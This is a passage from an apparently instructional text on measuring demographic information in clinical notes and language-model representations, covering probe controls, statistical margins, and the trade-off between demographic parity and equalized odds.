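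A second control separates gender from occupation. The analyst shuffles the gender labels among people with the same job and retrains the probe, which can then learn only how common each gender is in each job. For the biographies in 28 occupations, this control should score about 62%, which Jourdan and colleagues calculated from occupation alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both designs for a different purpose, with positions in a model's reasoning instead of patients and jobs.

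The shuffling must include the training labels. Barrett and colleagues cite accuracies of about 50% on a shuffled version of their data as a sign that their attackers were not too powerful. But that version contained only test texts, and any classifier scores about 50% on shuffled, balanced test labels.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Its new probe scored 74.48% on the control, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, although other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. Random labels are easy to learn when an embedding identifies each word exactly, and a patient's notes may likewise identify the patient. A high control score is therefore a reason to look for repeated people or texts, but it does not prove that the probe is too powerful.

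### How many test documents are enough

If a probe guesses at random between two equal groups, its accuracy on *n* independent test documents will be within about 0.98/√*n* of 50% in 95% of cases. The 0.98 is 1.96, the number of standard errors in a 95% margin, times 0.5, the standard deviation of a single guess. The last column shows the largest group gap compatible with a measured accuracy of exactly 50%. This gap is twice the margin and applies only to that probe's guesses.

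| Test documents | 95% margin around 50% accuracy | Gap still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | ±8.6 points | 17 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 6 points |
| 2,400 | ±2.0 points | 4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 2 points |

A test set made of a tenth of the n2c2 notes would contain 130 documents, and a probe that scored 50% on them might have a true accuracy of 58%. Avitan and colleagues used 2,400 test texts per language setting, so the distances from chance they report, 0 to 2 points, are within sampling error for a single setting.

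The margin is wider when documents come from the same people. Barrett and colleagues report 52.6% for gender on 49,600 tweets. If those tweets were independent, the margin would be ±0.4 points, but only 100 people wrote them. If a probe tends to make the same guess for all of one person's tweets, the margin is closer to the ±9.8 points for 100 documents, and 52.6% is consistent with chance. Barrett and colleagues do not mark that score as significant. They mark 50.7% on a collection of 6,400 tweets as significant, although it lies inside the ±1.2 points that independent tweets would give.

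A fall in the score may be due to chance. Suppose a probe is right about 84 of 130 notes before an edit (65%) and 75 after it (58%). The analyst should look at the notes whose result changed. If 25 went from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right, the difference is 9 out of 41 changes. Tossing a coin for each change would typically give a difference of about 6 (the square root of 41), so this fall could easily be luck.

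Trying many probes makes a high score by chance more likely. If 20 independent probes all guess at random on 130 notes, the chance that at least one scores above 58.6% is about 40%. The analyst should choose the strongest probe on a validation set and then score it once on the test set.

A permutation test needs no formula for the margin. The analyst shuffles the attribute labels many times, recalculates the result after each shuffle, and checks whether the real result is more extreme than 95% of the shuffled ones. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used ten shuffles to estimate a baseline, but ten are too few for a 95% threshold. Simai and colleagues used 500 shuffles to test directly whether their edited embeddings were statistically independent of race. For tweets labelled by whether they mention another user, they detected a dependence in none of 20 separate subsamples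 of 1,000 tweets, 4 of 20 with 2,000, and 13 of 20 with 5,000. The embeddings were the same throughout, so a researcher with only 1,000 tweets would have found no sign of race.

### From observed pattern to next check

| Observed pattern | Warranted conclusion | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The score drops to chance after a short training run | The probe has not learned any remaining cues | Train until the held-out score stops rising, from several starting points |
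| A probe trained on the original texts fails on the edited ones | Its old cues have gone or changed | Retrain it on edited texts |
| The attribute score and the useful task's score fall together | The edit damaged the texts generally or removed shared cues | Delete random words of matched frequency and compare |
| One kind of probe falls to chance and another does not | The attribute is still there in a form the first probe cannot use | Find the second probe's cues, and report the higher score |
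| The classifier that guided the edit is at chance | The edit defeated that classifier | Train a new one and test it on new people |
| The score falls in one collection but stays high in another | The deletion list fits the first collection | Draw up a list from both and test it on a third |
| The score falls to the level that occupation alone would give | The edit may have removed everything else, or damaged gender and occupation together | Shuffle labels within occupations, and score the people who break the pattern |
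| The score is at chance on 130 documents | This probe's accuracy is probably below 59% | Use thousands of documents from many people |
| Several fully trained probes are near chance on a large set of new people, and the useful task's score has held up | These probes find little, within the margin of error | Repeat the test when stronger models appear |

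## Whether less demographic information means less bias

Suppose an edit passes every check, so that several fully trained probes score near chance on notes about new patients and the diagnosis scores have held up. Software using these notes may still not treat women and men more fairly. That depends on what the hospital means by fairness and on whether the software relied on gender before the edit.

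### Reasons to expect fairer decisions

If the text contains no demographic information, every classifier that uses only the text satisfies demographic parity, meaning it gives a favourable prediction to the same share of each group.

Removing demographic information also blocks shortcuts, in which a model uses the attribute instead of the relevant evidence. Minot and colleagues cite research in which men received treatment more often than women with equally severe symptoms of coronary artery disease, irritable bowel syndrome or neck pain. A classifier trained on past treatment decisions could copy this pattern if the notes revealed which patients were women. Without that information, it would have to make the same prediction for patients whose notes describe the same symptoms.

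Some experiments support this argument. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained classifiers to predict people's occupations in the 28-occupation biography collection, using four versions of the word embeddings or the text. They then trained a probe to predict gender from each classifier's internal representation. The gap in the table is the difference between the share of women and the share of men in an occupation whom the classifier labelled correctly, averaged over occupations.

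| Version | Gender probe accuracy | Gap between women and men | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 9.1 points | 81.8% |
| Gendered words deleted from the text | 68% | 7.0 points | 80.4% |
| Standard debiasing of the embeddings | 88% | 11.9 points | 80.7% |
| Strong debiasing of the embeddings | 66% | 6.9 points | 81.7% |

Standard debiasing made the classifier more biased. It removes the gender component from neutral words but keeps it in words such as "he" and "she". About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their slight, erratic gender components had been obscuring the clear signal from the pronouns. Strong debiasing removes the component from every word. The probe's accuracy rose and fell with the classifier's bias, so in this experiment an analyst could have used it to detect the problem with standard debiasing.

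*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports a similar benefit for models that analyse chest X-rays. Erasing the age information that a linear probe could use reduced the disparities between age groups. A nonlinear probe still recovered sex almost perfectly after erasure (AUROC 0.994), but the gap between the sexes had been near zero from the start.

### Equal rates and equal errors

In the intensive-care database, about 20% of the women and 10% of the men had a urinary tract infection. Among 1,000 women and 1,000 men with these rates, a classifier that made no mistakes would flag 200 women and 100 men, violating demographic parity by 10 percentage points.

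To satisfy demographic parity, a classifier has to flag equally many women and men. If it flags 150 of each, the best it can do is the following:

| | Infected and flagged | Infected but missed | Healthy but flagged | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 women | 150 | 50 | 0 | 5% |
| 1,000 men | 100 | 0 | 50 | 5% |

Equalized odds, or equality of odds, instead requires equal rates among patients with the same true condition. The perfect classifier meets this standard. The classifier in the table does not, because it finds all the infected men but only 75% of the infected women, and it raises false alarms for 5.6% of the healthy men and none of the healthy women.

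No useful classifier can meet both standards when the groups' infection rates differ. Suppose a classifier flags a share *T* of infected patients and a share *F* of uninfected patients in each group. In a group with infection rate π, it flags a share *F* + (*T* - *F*)π of all patients. This share is the same for π = 0.20 and π = 0.10 only if *T* equals *F*, which means the classifier flags uninfected patients as often as infected ones.

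Demographic parity also has a minimum cost in accuracy. Every person by which the number flagged differs from the number infected is a mistake, so a group's error rate is at least the difference between its flagging rate and its infection rate. If a classifier flags a share *s* of both groups, the women's error rate is at least |*s* - 0.20| and the men's at least |*s* - 0.10|. Whatever *s* is, the two add up to at least 0.10. In general, with outcome rates π₀ and π₁ and error rates *e*₀ and *e*₁,

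$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

The errors can all fall on one group. Flagging 100 people of each sex would miss 100 infected women and make no mistakes about men. If a classifier only partly achieves parity, the bound falls by the size of the remaining gap between groups. Parikh and colleagues checked the bound in 2,040 evaluations, and none fell below it.

For eight of the ten diagnoses in the patient-notes study, women made up about the same share of patients with the diagnosis as of the whole database, so the bound is at most a few percentage points. For urinary tract infection, it is 10 points. A note that shows whether a patient has the infection therefore also helps predict gender, since guessing "woman" for every infected patient and "man" for everyone else gives a balanced accuracy of 0.55 and an MCC of about 0.14. An edit that lowers the best possible gender score to exactly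 chance must make the infection harder to detect.

This argument assumes that the recorded outcome is the true one. If the label is "received treatment" and doctors have undertreated women, the difference in rates partly reflects the doctors' behaviour. A classifier with equal rates would make more errors when scored against the recorded labels, but it might serve women better. Whether removing demographic information helps or harms therefore depends on whether the groups differ in their needs or have been treated unequally, and a probe cannot show which.

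### Seven prediction tasks

Parikh and colleagues tested the consequences on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, but not on text. To widen the differences in outcome rates, they deleted half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer. They compared ordinary models with models that used Fair Normalizing Flows to remove the attribute from their internal representations. To measure how much of the attribute remained, they used five kinds of probe and reported the highest AUROC.

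On the Dutch census data, the attribute's recoverability fell from 0.77 to 0.52, almost chance. The difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions fell from 0.30 to 0.01, as the theory predicts. But the equalized-odds gap, which measures how far the groups' error rates differ, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the AUROC for the useful task fell from 0.90 to 0.71. Full removal on the original Dutch data still left an equalized-odds gap of 0.27, so the deleted examples were not the main cause of the larger gap.

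The table shows all seven tasks. "Within outcomes" is an alternative method.

| Task | Equalized-odds gap, ordinary | Full removal | Within outcomes | Task AUROC, ordinary | Full removal | Within outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Adult (income) | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
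| Taiwan credit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| X-ray, fluid in the lungs | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Attempting full removal made errors less equal in four tasks and more equal in three, as measured by the equalized-odds gap. Removal was far from complete in the X-ray tasks, where probes still reached 0.62 and 0.64. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies also found benefits because their methods had removed only part of the information. They argue that ordinary models often encode more demographic information than the task needs, and that removing the excess can help.

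### Removing the attribute within each outcome

The alternative method makes the groups indistinguishable only among people with the same outcome. The representations of infected women should resemble those of infected men, and likewise for healthy women and men. A classifier that uses these representations automatically satisfies equalized odds, for the same reason that full removal guarantees demographic parity. The attribute remains somewhat predictable overall because more women than men are infected.

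On the Dutch data, this method kept the useful task's AUROC at 0.89 and reduced the equalized-odds gap to 0.03, though the parity gap stayed at 0.27. It also has costs:

- **The same prediction can mean different things.** Suppose a classifier flags 80% of infected patients and 10% of healthy ones in both sexes. It flags 240 women, of whom 160 (67%) are infected, and 170 men, of whom 80 (47%) are infected. A doctor should trust a flag more for a woman. On the Dutch data, the difference in this reliability grew from 0.27 to 0.34, though full removal raised it to 0.63.
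- **It can hide severity.** If infected men usually reach hospital sicker than infected women, making the two groups look alike hides a difference that doctors need.
- **It needs enough people in each subgroup.** Parikh and colleagues attribute the failure on Communities and Crime to a subgroup with fewer than 80 rows.
- **It applies to one outcome.** *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no fixed representation can guarantee equalized odds for arbitrary tasks. Notes edited to satisfy it for urinary tract infections may fail for osteoporosis.

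Full removal does better on the last point because demographic parity then holds for every task, but only in the population on which the editor achieved full removal. When Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal outcome rates and tested them on data with unequal rates, the demographic parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19 under full removal. Within-outcome removal kept the equalized-odds gap at 0.05 or less.

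For edited text, the analyst should also score the probe separately for each outcome. On the Dutch data, full removal brought recoverability down to 0.52 overall, but among people with the same outcome it was 0.79, slightly higher than before removal. The infection example shows how this can happen. Overall, the flags in the table contain no information about gender, since the classifier flags 150 people of each sex. Among infected patients, however, everyone it misses is a woman. Guessing "woman" for the missed patients and "man" for the rest is right for 25% of the infected women and all the infected men, a balanced accuracy of 0.625. The formula 2*b* - 1 then gives 0.25, which equals the difference between finding 75% of infected women and 100% of infected men.

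If the overall score is 0.55 and the scores among infected and uninfected patients are both 0.50, the remaining signal comes from the difference in infection rates, and no classifier can produce unequal error rates from these notes. If the overall score is 0.50 and the score among infected patients is 0.625, the edit looks complete, but a classifier could still miss infections at rates that differ by up to 25 points between the groups. The hospital has to repeat this test for each diagnosis it intends to predict, with far fewer notes for the rarer ones.

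### Words that reveal sex and matter to doctors

Minot and colleagues note that some connections between sex and medicine are "expected and desirable", while others may harm patients. Their deletion list contains words reflecting both kinds. The list includes hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid, because the condition is more common in women. Hypothyroidism also raises cholesterol, so deleting the word removes evidence for high blood fats, one of the ten diagnoses in the study.

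One way to sort words that reveal a patient's sex is to test whether each still helps predict the outcome among women alone and among men alone. "Hypothyroidism" should help predict high blood fats within each sex, so its value does not depend on revealing sex. "Prostate" helps distinguish one man's condition from another's. If "husband" improves predictions of urinary tract infection only because it identifies women, it is a proxy for sex. A hospital that considers sex relevant to this diagnosis could delete "husband" and give the classifier the recorded sex as an explicit input, so that anyone can measure how much the classifier relies on it.

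The method fails when the records are biased, as they may be if nurses miss paleness or bruising on darker skin. The words "pale" and "bruising" could then predict illness well among White patients and still lead a classifier to overlook Black patients with the same illness. A doctor reading the list might notice this problem, but the words would still pass a test of predictive value.

Shan and Mueller propose reducing the influence of demographic information only where it is irrelevant to the task. In their experiments, gender is relevant when a model classifies first names and irrelevant when it assigns people to professions. Applying this rule to patient notes requires a medical judgement about each word and each diagnosis, so clinicians should review the list before anyone deletes words. Patients and the people accountable for the hospital's decisions also have a claim to take part in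 choosing between equal rates and equal errors, because that choice determines which patients the mistakes affect.

### Information a model contains and information it uses

Even when an attribute is undesirable for a task, finding it in the text or in a model does not show that decisions depend on it. In the best of Shan and Mueller's gender experiments, switching off features in Gemma-2-9B reduced stereotyping of professions by 6.1%, while accuracy at recognising gender from names rose by 0.8%. For race, stereotyping fell by 34.2% and accuracy fell by 2.1%, but another way of selecting features increased racial stereotyping by more than 95%.

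Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared eight training methods on tweets and on biographies. For each method, they measured how accurately a new probe recovered the protected attribute and how much the trained model's rate of correct predictions differed between groups. The table shows four of the methods.

| Method | Tweets, probe accuracy | Tweets, gap between groups | Biographies, probe accuracy | Biographies, gap between groups |
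|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9% | 38.8 points | 98.0% | 14.9 points |
| Adversarial training | 78.8% | 9.6 points | 88.6% | 9.4 points |
| Training that mixes the groups' representations | 54.2% | 11.9 points | 76.3% | 15.7 points |
| Model given the attribute, with balanced training | 100% | 9.9 points | 100% | 9.6 points |

The model that was given the attribute had smaller gaps between groups than the model that hid it best, because balanced training had stopped the first model from learning the skewed connection between group and answer. Across methods, the correlation between hiding the attribute and treating groups equally was 0.072 on tweets and -0.222 on biographies. These coefficients come from only five families of methods, so there could still be a real relationship, but the individual results show that a low probe score is neither necessary nor sufficient for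 small gaps. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) likewise separates a model's associations with groups from its performance on them.

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies. They measured bias as the correlation between an occupation's share of women and how much more often the model correctly identified women than men in that occupation. This correlation was 0.76 after ordinary training. Deleting gendered words from the training biographies lowered it only to 0.70, although gender became much harder to extract from the model. Training on equal numbers of women and men in each occupation lowered it to 0.32, but gender remained nearly as easy to extract as before.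 Information that remains in a model can still become a problem later, even if the model does not currently use it.

Orgad and colleagues then froze both models and retrained only the final layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. The balanced model's correlation jumped from 0.32 to 0.70, while the other model's barely changed, at 0.71. The high attribute score had correctly indicated that the bias could return if someone reused the model. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found a related effect for biases unrelated to demographics: training a model towards unbiased predictions made the biased features easier to extract.

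*The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on patient phenotyping* (Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah, 2023), a study of psychiatric diagnoses, shows that an apparently successful attribute score can accompany worse behaviour. The study replaced gendered words in MIMIC-III training notes with neutral ones such as "patient". Gender classifiers trained on the edited notes had a balanced accuracy of 0.32 to 0.37 on unedited notes. The paper concludes that too little gender information was left to use, but these scores do not support that. The training and test notes differed, and the classifiers were wrong so consistently that reversing their predictions would give a balanced accuracy of 0.63 to 0.68.

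They then gave each depression classifier 211 test notes in two versions, one with male and one with female pronouns. One classifier changed its answer for 4% of the pairs when trained on the original notes and for 25% when trained on neutral notes. The version trained on neutral notes had never seen these pronouns in training, so it had not learned to ignore the associations its word embeddings gave them. Training on the original notes together with gender-swapped copies reduced the figure to 0%. Neutralizing the training notes might have worked if the hospital had also neutralized every note the classifier later processed.

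To measure more directly how much a model uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's representations and observed how its word predictions changed. How well a probe could predict a property did not correlate with how much BERT depended on it. According to *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), such a result is credible if the model's performance falls more than it does when researchers remove the same amount of random information, and performance should recover when they restore the property.

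A hospital could do the same with gender in a diagnosis classifier. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, the method assumes that researchers can remove one property without disturbing others. Kumar and colleagues showed that INLP, the removal method used in the 2021 experiments, can also damage features correlated with the target. The 2025 study therefore replaced it with more precise methods.

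### Measurements to report with the attribute score

All of these results point to measuring the decisions themselves. *Fairness-aware Summarization for Justified Decision-Making* (2021) does this for texts that justify decisions, reporting how well a classifier can recover the protected attribute together with the groups' differences in wrongful passes and wrongful failures. For a diagnosis classifier, the hospital could report the following:

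| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of each group that the classifier flags | Departures from demographic parity |
| Missed cases and false alarms in each group | Departures from equalized odds |
| Share of flagged patients in each group who have the condition | Flags that mean different things for women and men |
| Share of notes whose prediction changes when only the gendered words change | Direct use of explicit cues |
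| Attribute score among patients with the condition and among those without | Room for unequal errors in classifiers that nobody has built yet |

The swap test is the easiest to run, but it can miss proxies. A classifier that relies on "husband" may give the same answer after "she" becomes "he". *DeVisE* (2025) tests medical language models by varying age, gender and ethnicity in admission notes. It uses notes built from templates as well as real ones, so that nothing else in the templated text varies. If the software also writes explanations, the hospital should compare those too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that a model may keep its final answer but add assumptions about a patient's lifestyle or pain when given the patient's demographic group.

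Comparing error rates between groups requires many patients. If a classifier finds about 75% of infections, the sampling error on the difference in detection rates between women and men is about 12 percentage points in either direction with 100 infected patients of each sex, and about 4 points with 1,000 of each. A small hospital may therefore be unable to detect a serious gap from its own records, and would have to pool results with other hospitals that use the same software.
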